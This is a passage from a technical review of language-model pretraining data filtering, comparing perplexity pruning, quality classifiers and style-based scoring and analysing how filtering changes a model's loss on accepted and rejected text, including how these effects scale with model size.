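3. Compute the reference model's perplexity on every document in the second part and rank the documents.
4. Keep one band of the ranking and train the final model on it.

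If developers keep half of the documents, the low band is the half the reference model predicts best, the high band is the half it predicts worst, and the middle band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of perplexity.

Older filters such as CCNet's use a reference model trained on Wikipedia, so a high perplexity mainly means that a page is unlike an encyclopedia. Ankner and colleagues instead train the reference model on a random sample of the corpus being pruned, and treat a document's perplexity as an estimate of its difficulty.

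*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that selecting for low perplexity also brings in simple and repetitive text. The sample documents in *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) include three passages from websites' terms of use, which are easy to predict because many sites use nearly the same wording.

### Opposite effects on the test loss

Marion and colleagues pruned a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl from which rules had already removed repetitive, explicit and toxic documents. They kept 10% to 70% of it, choosing documents with low, middle or high perplexity under reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their final models had 124 million parameters and trained on 33 billion tokens, so a model given half of the data went through it about nine times. They measured each model's perplexity on an unpruned held-out set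 of 266 million tokens.

The best of these models trained on the middle 50% of the text, ranked by perplexity under the largest reference model. Its test perplexity was 0.97% lower than a model trained on everything, or about 0.01 nats per token. Training on the low-perplexity band gave the worst results. With final models of 1.5 billion parameters, pruning lowered perplexity by up to 1.5%, or 0.015 nats per token. Some of that may be chance, because random pruning also beat the unpruned model at this size, and discarding text at random shouldn't help. Perplexity pruning still did better than random pruning at every percentage.

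Ankner and colleagues used a reference model with 125 million parameters to prune two more varied corpora, the Pile and Dolma. General web text makes up 16% of the Pile, while 81% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl. They trained final models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, running each setting twice, and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks, with scores scaled so that random guessing gets zero. Keeping half of the documents worked well on both corpora, but the best documents to keep were those with high perplexity in the Pile and those with medium perplexity in Dolma.

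| | The Pile, high half | Dolma, middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Test perplexity, 1 billion parameters | 7.83 → 8.51 | 13.53 → 14.33 |
| Change in loss, nats per token | +0.083 | +0.057 |
| Benchmark average, 1 billion parameters | 13.73 → 15.62 | 13.84 → 15.35 |
| Benchmark average, 3 billion parameters | 18.63 → 20.67 | 19.20 → 19.79 |

The largest benchmark gain, 2.04 points, came from the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the pruned Pile. Ankner and colleagues report test perplexity only for the smaller models, so the increase in loss that came with this gain is unknown. Keeping the low-perplexity half of the Pile reduced the smaller model's benchmark average by 4.2 points, while keeping the middle half reduced it by 0.2.

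The size of the reference model may explain why the two teams found opposite effects on the test loss. In Marion and colleagues' experiments, pruning with the 52-billion-parameter reference model gave a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result with a 124-million-parameter one. This implies that pruning with the small reference model left perplexity about 1.3% higher than no pruning. Both teams therefore found that pruning with a small reference model makes the original corpus harder to predict.

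Ankner and colleagues argue that test loss isn't a fair measure of a model trained on pruned data, because pruning deliberately changes the distribution the model learns. They recommend benchmarks instead, but benchmarks give little information about the discarded text.

### The test loss as a weighted average

Held-out text from the unpruned corpus contains both accepted and rejected documents. If w is the share of its tokens that are in accepted documents, then for any model

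L(test) = w × L(A) + (1 − w) × L(R)

The loss is an average over tokens, so the average for the whole is the weighted average of the parts. Perplexities have to be converted to losses first. Applying the formula to both models and subtracting gives

change in test loss = w × (change on A) + (1 − w) × (change on R)

In the illustrative example from the first section, filtering lowered the loss on accepted text by 0.05 nats and raised the loss on rejected text by 0.25 nats, so the change in test loss depends on how much of the test text the filter accepts.

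| Share accepted (w) | Contribution of accepted text | Contribution of rejected text | Change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.045 | +0.025 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | +0.125 | +0.100 |
| 0.1 | −0.005 | +0.225 | +0.220 |

When the filter accepts half of the text, the test loss rises by 0.10, even though the model improves on accepted text. The test loss falls when the filter accepts 90%, so it doesn't reveal that the model gets worse on rejected text. The filter contrast is 0.30 in all three cases.

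Neither Marion and colleagues nor Ankner and colleagues report the losses on accepted and rejected text separately. They could have done so by scoring the test documents with the reference model and splitting them at the perplexity cutoffs used for the training documents.

A single test loss can set a lower limit on how much the loss on rejected text rose, though it can't determine the changes on rejected and accepted text separately. The model trained on the pruned Pile saw about twice as much accepted text as the model trained on the full Pile, so its loss on accepted text probably didn't rise. If that loss stayed the same and half of the test tokens were in accepted documents, the loss on rejected text rose by 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17 nats. If the loss on accepted text fell, the rise on rejected text was larger. The same calculation for Dolma gives a rise of at least 0.11 nats.

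These figures are also lower limits for the filter contrast. They depend on accepted and rejected documents having about the same average length, which is uncertain for the Pile. Filtering can also slightly raise the loss on accepted text. One of the toxicity filters raised it by 0.02 nats, and a rise of that size would reduce the figure for rejected text in the Pile from 0.17 to 0.15.

The results from Marion and colleagues don't usefully limit how much the loss could have changed on accepted and rejected text separately. With half of the text accepted, a fall of 0.01 nats in the test loss could come from a fall of 0.02 on accepted text and no change on rejected text, or from a fall of 0.10 on accepted text and a rise of 0.08 on rejected text.

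### Stricter selection in QuRating

Wettig and colleagues compared perplexity pruning with selecting text by ratings for four qualities, including writing style and educational value. To produce the ratings, they had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts and trained a smaller model on the results. For each selection, they took 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on them.

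They either kept only the top-rated documents or sampled at random, with higher-rated documents more likely to be chosen. In the mildest version of the sampling, a document rated two standard deviations below average was still about 37% as likely to be chosen as an average one. The table shows some of the results, with changes in loss calculated from the perplexities.

| Selection | Test perplexity | Change in loss | Benchmark average |
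|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | – | 44.9 |
| Lowest perplexity | 11.92 | +0.29 | 41.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 9.97 | +0.11 | 43.5 |
| Writing style, mild sampling | 8.90 | −0.01 | 45.0 |
| Educational value, mild sampling | 8.91 | −0.01 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, top-rated only | 10.59 | +0.17 | 46.7 |

Each selection contains only about 12% of the corpus, so most of the test text is text that the strict filters rejected. If selecting the lowest-perplexity documents left the loss on accepted text unchanged, the loss on rejected text rose by 0.32 nats. Even if the loss on accepted text fell by 0.5 nats, the rise on rejected text would be only 0.39 nats. For the highest-perplexity documents, the same assumptions give a rise of 0.12 to 0.19 nats on rejected text.

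Sampling for writing style gave the lowest perplexity of any selection of this size, 8.90, but raised the benchmark average by only 0.1 points. Sampling for educational value raised it by 1.8 points with a perplexity of 8.91, a difference too small to rank the two by perplexity. The two selections for educational value show a clearer mismatch between perplexity and benchmark results, because their losses differed by 0.17 nats but their benchmark averages were the same.

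The average loss over a whole corpus can also hide a large increase on a small part of it. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the documents rated highest for facts and trivia, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.46 to 32.15, an increase in loss of 1.22 nats per token. Wikipedia makes up 3% of the corpus, so this added only about 0.04 nats per token to the overall loss. The increase probably occurred because the ratings favour English, while the corpus includes Wikipedia articles in other languages.

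Wettig and colleagues found that both kinds of perplexity pruning did worse on benchmarks than random selection, whereas Ankner and colleagues found a clear gain from high-perplexity documents on the Pile. One possible reason for the difference is that Wettig and colleagues kept the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources fixed. Pruning the Pile changed those proportions considerably, and some of the benchmark gain may have come from the new mixture.

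### When the filter is itself a loss

As with *LegalOne*'s threshold, the raw gap here mostly reflects how the filter chose the documents. Suppose the average loss is 1.5 nats on the easier half of a corpus and 3.0 on the harder half, with similar values for all models. Before filtering has had any effect, the raw gap is about −1.5 if the filter keeps the harder half and about +1.5 if it keeps the easier half. An effect of 0.17 nats would be hard to notice in either case. If the filter keeps the middle band, the rejected text includes both the easiest and the hardest documents, and an experimenter should report the two groups separately.

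How hard a text is to predict also differs from how much filtering affects the model's loss on it. A page of random characters has a high loss under any model, and removing such pages from training can't raise their loss much, because no amount of training would make them predictable.

By contrast, the text that pruning removed from the Pile was easy to predict, and a model trained without it could fail to learn a lot. Pruning removed half of the documents. General web sources nearly doubled their share of the corpus, so nearly all of their text stayed. The shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and the medical archive PubMed Central fell by at least a factor of three, so pruning removed at least five sixths of the code and papers. Code and papers are easier to predict than web pages. In the *QuRating* experiments, the model trained on random documents had a perplexity of 2.58 on GitHub and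 5.21 on arXiv, compared with 9.81 on Common Crawl.

The benchmark scores are consistent with this. For the 3-billion-parameter model, pruning the Pile reduced the score for symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic and algorithms, from 4.88 to 2.91, while scores in the other four categories improved. Ankner and colleagues suggest further research on tasks related to the heavily pruned sources.

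The unfiltered model should be the same size as the filtered model and separate from the reference model. Reusing the reference model, which was trained on a random sample of the unpruned corpus, would save a training run but bias the contrast. Documents fall in the high band partly because they are hard for every model and partly because the reference model happened to do badly on them. If the filter rejects the high band, the reference model's loss on rejected text is therefore too high and the contrast is too small. Rejecting the low band instead makes the contrast too large.

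### Recent practice and evidence

Developers still use perplexity pruning, but they differ on which documents to remove. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing high-perplexity documents from scanned text because many contain character-recognition errors. The developers set a threshold for each corpus by inspecting its documents. *LegalOne* also removes only high-perplexity documents. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on a code-completion model, cites Ankner and colleagues but removes both the 5% of training samples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest.

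These choices don't necessarily contradict the results on the Pile. Much of the text in the Pile and Dolma had already been filtered by other means, so the high-perplexity documents that remained were less likely to be garbage.

Other recent results cast doubt on perplexity as a measure of a document's value for training. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares the perplexity of code samples with estimates of how much each sample influences performance on programming tasks. The estimates varied little with perplexity, and the study concludes that perplexity is ineffective for finding the most useful samples. Samples with mid-range perplexity tended to be the least useful, whereas Marion and colleagues got their best results with the middle band. However, the differences were very small and the pattern varied between tasks.

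Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced the reference model with a count of how common each token is in the corpus. Their filter uses the mean and standard deviation of these frequencies in each document. They report that it had the highest average score on 20 benchmarks and took less than a thousandth of the time of perplexity pruning. They also argue that perplexity is unreliable for noisy text unlike the reference model's training data.

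Their filter doesn't avoid the problem with the raw gap. If the frequencies are on a logarithmic scale, their mean is equivalent to the loss of a simple model that ignores context. Documents full of rare tokens would tend to be hard for other models to predict, with or without filtering.

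## Quality classifiers: loss by score

The pruning experiments produced one test loss for the whole corpus, so they don't show which documents became harder to predict. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss separately for ten groups of documents, sorted by quality-classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. All ten groups came from the classifier's reference set, so these measurements don't include the web pages that the filter discarded. The researchers, most of them at Apple, published a revised version in 2026 as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

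### How the classifier ranks documents

The classifier compares web text from RedPajama-V2, a corpus of about 32 trillion tokens, with a much smaller reference set of trusted text. The filtering takes four steps:

1. An existing neural network called sBert turns each document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for documents with similar meanings.
2. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, trains on equal numbers of reference documents and web documents and learns to tell them apart.
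3. The classifier gives each web document a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the document looks like reference text.
4. The filter keeps the top-scoring fraction k of the web documents, so k is the acceptance rate.

Nait Saada and colleagues tried five reference sets. OpenOrca contains 3 million texts generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and KnowledgePile contains 1 million documents from scientific blogs and papers. The others were a collection of mathematical web pages, the trusted set used for DataComp-LM's classifier, and ARC-Easy, part of the ARC science questions, which also served as the main benchmark. The researchers always kept enough web text to train a model without repeating any of it, so a smaller k changed the kind of text in training but not the amount.

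If the classifier were as accurate as possible, its score for a document x would be

s(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the document's probabilities in the reference set and in the web corpus. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / [r(x) + 1], with r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

The score always rises with r(x), so both rank documents in the same order. This ratio, called a likelihood ratio, measures how many times as common a document is in the reference set as on the web.

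Filtering by this ranking can discard text that is very common in the reference set. Suppose chemistry problems make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, while news articles make up 10% of both. Chemistry problems have a ratio of 20 and a score of 0.95, and news articles have a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.5. A strict filter would keep the chemistry and discard the news, although the reference set contains five times as much news as chemistry. A real classifier only approximates these scores, because it works from 384 numbers per document rather than the true probabilities.

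### Benchmark accuracy and loss on the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each, using different reference sets and values of k. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally improved as k shrank, but with the mathematical reference set it dropped at the smallest values of k, probably because the selected text had become too specialized.

They also measured each model's loss on the reference set. If the filter selected text that resembled the reference set, this loss should have fallen as k fell. It did for ARC-Easy, but for the other four sets the loss fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

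Nait Saada and colleagues interpret this loss as a distance between the reference set and the filtered corpus. For a model that has learned the filtered distribution p_f, the loss on a reference document is

−ln p_f(x) = −ln p_ref(x) + ln[p_ref(x) / p_f(x)]

Averaging over the reference set gives

loss on the reference set = H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered)

The first term is the entropy of the reference set, which is the loss a perfect model of that set would have. It doesn't depend on k, so a rise in loss must come from the KL divergence. On this reading, the right-hand side of the U means that strict filtering moved the training text away from the set it was meant to resemble.

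The argument assumes a perfect learner, whose loss would be infinite if any reference documents fell below the filter's cutoff. The entropy still cancels when we compare two models, so the curve is good evidence that strict filtering made the reference set harder to predict, but much weaker evidence about the distance between the two distributions.

Importance sampling, another selection method, is meant to give the training text the same mixture of documents as the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues used a version that sorts documents into clusters and samples web text from RedPajama-V2 so that each cluster has about the same share as in the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, training on this sample gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than training on the classifier's selection. RedPajama-V2 therefore contained text more useful for predicting OpenOrca than the text the classifier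 selected.

However, the classifier gave better ARC-Easy accuracy in that comparison. Importance sampling did better only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. A developer who wants a high benchmark score may therefore have good reason to choose a filter that raises loss on its own reference set.

### Loss in ten score bands

To find out where the loss was rising, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the documents in KnowledgePile with the classifier and divided them by score into ten equal bands. They measured each filtered model's loss on each band.

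As k shrank, the loss fell steadily on the top band and rose sharply on the bottom band. Only the high-scoring bands improved throughout, and averaging the loss over all ten bands produced the U-shaped curve. The following illustrative numbers, with three bands instead of ten, show how averaging can produce this shape.

| Web documents kept | Loss, top band | Loss, middle band | Loss, bottom band | Average |
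|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 2.85 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 2.95 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.05 |

From the first row to the second, the drop in loss on the higher bands outweighs the rise on the bottom band, so the average falls. In the last row, the rise on the bottom band is larger than the drop on the top band. The average is only 0.05 nats from its starting value, but the gap between the top and bottom bands has grown from zero to 0.65 nats.

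This is probably because a stricter cutoff excludes more of the reference set. For example, if 5% of web documents and 60% of KnowledgePile documents score above 0.9, a filter that keeps the top 5% of a web crawl would reject text like four of the ten KnowledgePile bands. The model would then train on very little such text, and its predictions for those bands would get worse.

Nait Saada and colleagues express this by writing the filtered distribution as a reweighted version of the reference distribution:

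p_f(x) = w(x) × p_ref(x)

The weight w(x) is zero for documents below the cutoff and proportional to 1/r(x) for documents above it, so the filter selects from the reference set as well as from the web. Accepted documents just above the cutoff get the most weight. A document with a ratio of 10 gets twice the weight of one with a ratio of 20, because the web contains more text of the first kind relative to the reference set. The filtered corpus therefore does not keep the best reference documents in their original proportions.

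This experiment gives the clearest measurement of how a filter's effect on loss grows as the filter gets stricter. Each curve uses the same test documents, so their difficulty can't explain a change along the curve. The top and bottom curves also move in opposite directions, which rules out a general loss of ability as the cause. Welbl and colleagues' toxicity experiment showed a similar pattern, but it used three thresholds and compared loss on only two groups of documents.

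The experiment still doesn't measure the loss on rejected web text. KnowledgePile's bottom band consists of documents from scientific sources that the classifier can't easily distinguish from ordinary web pages. The documents the filter discards from RedPajama-V2 presumably include shopping pages, spam and text with broken formatting. Filtering could raise the loss more on these pages than on the bottom band because they differ more from the accepted text, or it could raise the loss less because some of them contain nothing a model could learn to predict. The same classifier can score held-out pages from RedPajama-V2, so repeating the measurement on discarded text would require no new training runs.

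Part of the fall in loss on the top score band must come from the fixed training budget, because a stricter filter filled more of that budget with text like that in the band.

The bands also help explain why benchmark accuracy improved while the average loss got worse. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the high-scoring bands were closer to ARC-Easy in sBert's embeddings. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either the top tenth of KnowledgePile or an equal number of tokens from the whole set, and only the top tenth helped on ARC-Easy. In the revised version, they add that training on filtered web text can work better than training on the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough.

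### Training on one score band and testing on another

Nait Saada and colleagues also trained a model on each of several selections of web text and tested every model on every selection. This gives direct evidence about web pages that a filter would discard. If L(k, k′) is the loss on selection k′ of a model trained on selection k, each entry in their matrix is

M(k, k′) = L(k, k′) − L(k′, k′)

An entry is positive when the model predicts selection k′ worse than a model trained on that selection does, and negative when it predicts k′ better, even though the other model was trained on that kind of text. Subtracting L(k′, k′) removes the effect of the test documents' difficulty, as comparing with the unfiltered model does in the filter contrast.

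There are two series of selections, both with OpenOrca as the reference set. One keeps the top k% of all documents, so the top 50% includes the top 10%. The other uses exclusive bands, which contain only documents with scores between two cutoffs. Exclusive bands are better for studying discarded text because the training and test selections don't overlap.

The aim was to test whether higher-scoring text is cleaner, in the sense of better data-conditioned. If it were, a model trained on any score band would predict text from each lower band better than a model trained on that lower band.

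The exclusive bands did not follow that order. Models trained on bands with average scores predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on that text, and the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5%. For some pairs of bands, neither had an advantage. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the average bands may contain more diverse text.

The result for the top 5% is surprising because a model should normally do best on the kind of text it trained on. It suggests that a very strict classifier filter can make a model worse at predicting even the text the filter accepts. But developers could rely on this finding only if another selection consistently beat the top 5% in repeated runs and at larger scales.

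The matrix doesn't directly give the effect of filtering, because its baseline is a specialist model and not an unfiltered one. A model trained on the top 10% may predict the bottom band worse than the specialist does, but the unfiltered model probably does too. The first series of selections can supply the missing baseline if it includes the whole corpus, or k = 1. M(k, 1) is then the change that filtering makes to the loss on the whole corpus, and −M(1, k) is the change on accepted text. If accepted documents contain a share w of the corpus's tokens, the weighted-average formula used for perplexity pruning gives

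filter contrast = [M(k, 1) + M(1, k)] / (1 − w)

For example, suppose w is 0.1, M(k, 1) is 0.12 and M(1, k) is 0.06. The contrast is 0.18/0.9 = 0.20 nats, made up of a rise of 0.14 on rejected text and a fall of 0.06 on accepted text. An experimenter with such a matrix can therefore calculate the contrast for discarded web text without training another model.

### Whether clean text helps on shuffled text

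To check that their test could detect quality, Nait Saada and colleagues created text of controlled quality by randomly shuffling the tokens within some RedPajama-V2 documents. They varied the share of shuffled documents from none to all. Mohri and colleagues also created low-quality text, but to test how much bad data a model can tolerate.

As expected, a model trained on a set with fewer shuffled documents usually had a lower loss on a more heavily shuffled set than a model trained on that more shuffled set. The order was reversed for one pair, the two worst sets, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Models trained on entirely unshuffled text were also an exception.

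A lower loss on a heavily shuffled set doesn't mean that ordinary text taught the model to predict shuffled documents. Except at the extreme end, the test sets contain ordinary documents too. Suppose that one model trains on a set with 20% shuffled documents, another on a set with 60%, and both take a test with 60%. The first model has trained on twice as much ordinary text. If its loss is 0.10 nats lower on the ordinary documents and 0.02 higher on the shuffled ones, the average change is

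0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.6 × 0.02 = −0.028 nats

The first model performs better, although it predicts shuffled documents slightly worse. A model can learn little from random word order beyond how common each word is, so it needs few examples of it. Measuring loss separately on the two kinds of document would show whether this happened.

The same reasoning may explain the exception. A model that has never trained on shuffled text predicts words that fit the grammar of the previous ones, so it can give high probability to the wrong words at every step. This would be an extreme case of the coverage part, and training on a small number of shuffled documents might remove most of it.

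### Predictions for larger models

Nait Saada and colleagues repeated the shuffling experiment with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each pair of training and test sets, they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants A, α, B and β describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D increase, and E is the loss the formula predicts for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text. They could then use the formula to predict the matrix for sizes they had not trained.

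As the predicted models grew, cleaner training text gave a lower loss in mostly the same combinations, but with more training tokens it did so in fewer. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the effect depends only mildly on scale, and in the revised version they recommend small experiments as a reliable way to estimate this kind of quality.

These predictions cover only shuffled text, so they don't show how losses on classifier score bands would change with scale. The extrapolation to infinite scale is also uncertain because the largest models trained on only about 120 billion tokens. Cleaner text gives no advantage under perfect training, so any advantage that remains at the limit must come from training that stays imperfect at every scale or from errors in the fit.

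They separately used benchmark accuracy to find the best value of k at different model sizes and training lengths. After allowing for noise, they found no clear trend.

### Length, style and topic in the scores

A difference in loss between score bands could also reflect document length, style or topic, because a classifier may use any feature that distinguishes the reference set from the web. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the OpenOrca classifier favoured short documents. Changing which OpenOrca documents they trained it on did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the web documents in the training set.

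The KnowledgePile classifier did not have this length bias, so length is unlikely to explain the results for the ten bands. But Nait Saada and colleagues did not control for topic or style. If the top band contained mostly research papers and the bottom band mostly informal blog posts, a stricter filter could raise the loss on the bottom band by removing informal writing, whatever its quality. They also used sBert for the main experiments, and a classifier that relies on individual words might sort the same documents differently.

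In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the role of style by instructing a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. Three quality classifiers then scored both versions of each document on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Classifier | Rise in mean score | Mean before rewriting | Mean after rewriting |
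|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

With a threshold of 3, each classifier would have accepted between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents after scoring their originals 2 or less. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also compared FineWeb-Edu scores across 26 topics. Rewriting raised the average score in every topic. The original documents' scores varied widely by topic, with science near the top.

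The likelihood-ratio argument doesn't apply directly to the three classifiers, because they predict a language model's ratings of educational value, whereas Nait Saada and colleagues' classifier distinguishes two collections of text. Some rewritten documents may also have deserved a higher score, since rewriting can make a confused page easier to follow. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents, and the human ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. These were the documents whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary web pages.

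Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz show that a filter can separate two documents with nearly the same content. A model trained on the accepted documents might then predict the wording of rejected documents poorly, even if it has learned their subject well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train language models on the original and rewritten text, so their results don't show how much style affects the loss.

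### Reference loss in later experiments

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which shares one researcher with the Apple experiments, also measured loss on a classifier's reference data, but with a limited supply of high-scoring text. It scored web documents with DataComp-LM's classifier and mixed the top-scoring ones with unselected text from the same corpus. The strictest selection kept the top 1% (26 million tokens), and the broadest kept the top 20% (982 million tokens).

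The top 5% gave the lowest loss during the first 5 billion training tokens, but after that the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 nats per token with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to repetition. If a tenth of a 30-billion-token run comes from a selection of 26 million tokens, the model goes through that selection about 115 times.

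The models in the Apple experiments never repeated their training text, so repetition can't explain the U-shaped curves there. A strict filter can therefore raise the loss on reference text in two ways, by leaving out some kinds of text and by forcing the model to reuse what remains. Sedova and colleagues' mixtures always include unselected text, which reduces the first problem, so their experiment provides little evidence of how much a strict filter would harm a model trained only on the text it selects.

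*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) compares 1-billion-parameter models trained on low-, medium- and high-quality text. Benchmark results improved with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. However, each model went through the same billion tokens 96 times, and the researchers suspect that overconfident predictions distorted the loss. After so many repetitions, a model can assign a very low probability to a correct but unexpected token, which raises its average loss even if it still chooses the right answer on a benchmark.

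## Whether the effect shrinks with model size and compute

On clean text, the benefit of filtering shrinks as model size and training compute grow, and filtering can eventually make predictions worse. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a fixed sample of web text and found that large enough models, given enough training, predict clean text best when the sample is unfiltered. They did not report how well the models predict the discarded documents. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that removed medical text, in which the harm from filtering grew with scale.

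### Filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues drew samples, which they call pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They compared the smallest pool with five filtered versions of it. The three loosest filters kept 50.4%, 45.3% and 28.2% of the tokens. The rules behind RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DataComp-LM pipeline kept 2.1%.

They then trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on each version for as many epochs (complete passes) as the training run required. For every run they tuned the weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small and so limits memorization.

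Filtering still helped the smallest models. For models with about 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool gave a lower loss than every filtered version if training ran long enough. Scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks were much noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

To study larger pools, Mohri and colleagues looked for the crossing point with RefinedWeb, which is the smallest number of training steps at which a model trained on the pool beats the best result a model of the same size gets from the RefinedWeb version after any number of steps. The comparison is fair to the filter because the filtered model can stop before too much repetition harms it. The table gives approximate crossing points for models of 1 billion parameters. The second and last columns are calculated from the others.

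| Pool, tokens | Left after RefinedWeb's rules | Epochs of the pool needed to win | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 87 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 260 million | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.3 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

A pool 15 times as large therefore needs about 150 times as much training before unfiltered text works better than filtered text. Larger models reach this crossing point in fewer epochs. Models with 80 million parameters have a crossing point for the smallest pool but none for the largest, so more training would not have made up for their size.

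### The missing loss on rejected text

The test sets were C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered web text, and Cosmopedia, which a language model generated. The experiment therefore mostly measures the loss on accepted text, and the result means that L_u(A) falls below L_f(A).

That doesn't tell us whether the filter contrast shrinks. Suppose that a large unfiltered model beats the filtered one by 0.05 nats on accepted text and by 0.40 nats on rejected text. Then

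filter contrast = 0.40 + (−0.05) = 0.35

The contrast is larger than the 0.30 in the first section's example, even though filtering no longer lowers the loss on any text. It would shrink only if the filtered model also caught up on rejected text.

The test sets aren't quite accepted text either, because none of the five filters produced them. Most C4 pages would probably fail a classifier as strict as DataComp-LM's. A model trained on that classifier's selection may do badly on C4 partly because it has seen too few ordinary web pages. In that case, its loss on C4 would in effect be a loss on rejected text.

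### Shuffled text and the first token

Mohri and colleagues also tested documents whose words had been shuffled. They added these documents to the 670-million-token pool until the additions were twice the size of the original pool. A 330-million-parameter model trained on this mixture had a lower average loss on Common Crawl text than one trained on the original pool alone.

The advantage shrank as Mohri and colleagues narrowed the measurement from the whole text to its opening, and it disappeared on the first token. At that point the model cannot tell whether it is reading a normal document or a shuffled one. Normal documents tend to start with certain words, whereas a shuffled document can start with any word in it.

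The expectation part predicts this pattern. If two thirds of the training documents are shuffled, a perfect learner expects a normal document with a probability of one third. Its extra loss on a normal document is then at most

ln(1 ÷ 1/3) = ln 3 = 1.1 nats

and most of that comes in the first few tokens. For example, suppose that 3% of normal documents start with "The", and that "The" makes up 0.5% of all words. The perfect learner gives "The" a probability of 1/3 × 3% + 2/3 × 0.5% = 1.3% at the start of a document, so its loss there rises by 0.8 nats. Over the 1,024 tokens that these models read at a time, the full 1.1 nats adds only 0.001 nats per token. Any small improvement in predicting the rest of the document outweighs it.

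The same reasoning applies to unfiltered web text. A perfect learner trained on everything would have a loss on accepted text only a few thousandths of a nat per token higher than if it had trained on accepted text alone, so junk in the training data should barely raise a good enough model's loss on that text. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that real models get close enough to this limit to benefit from the extra text.

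Mohri and colleagues published the loss by position only for shuffled text, where neither model trained on filtered data, so the curve doesn't show where in a document a filter's effect appears.

### Why a larger model can tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text with components that don't interfere with those for good text, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model, which predicts an output Y by multiplying an input X by a matrix of rank r. The rank limits how many independent patterns the model can store, so it stands in for model size.

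The data comes from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn. The inputs of different tasks point in perpendicular directions, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The lowest possible average error is then

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

Here ρ is the number of independent patterns in the data, and the σ² terms are their strengths, in decreasing order. A pattern is stronger if its task is more common or has a larger effect on the output. A model of rank r learns the r strongest patterns and misses the others. If r is at least ρ, the sum is empty and only unavoidable noise remains.

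Suppose two patterns from spam have strengths of 4 and 2, and one pattern from good prose has a strength of 1. A model of rank 2 learns both spam patterns and nothing about the prose. If a filter removes the spam, the same model learns the prose perfectly. A model of rank 3 learns all three patterns even without the filter.

The proof covers unlimited data and a model far simpler than a language model. It also assumes that the input always reveals the task, which isn't true of real text. The clearest exception is the first token of a document, which has no input before it, and the shuffled-text experiment shows that the benefit of bad text vanishes there. The argument also implies that a model that can store every pattern will predict spam well if it trains on spam. A model of the same size trained on filtered data has no spam patterns to store, so in this simple case the effect on rejected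 text does not shrink as the model grows.

Some bad text should harm even a large model. If enough documents state that the capital of France is Copenhagen, the model will learn that. Mohri and colleagues work out when removing documents helps in such cases, for a predictor that answers by a weighted vote of similar training examples. If P is the share of the vote for the correct answer, filtering lowers the loss on that answer by

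−ln[P + (1 − P) × (share of wrong examples kept ÷ share of right examples kept)]

The result is positive only if the filter keeps a smaller share of wrong examples than of right ones. For example, if P is 0.9 and a filter keeps 5% of the wrong examples but only 2% of the right ones, the loss rises by 0.14 nats.

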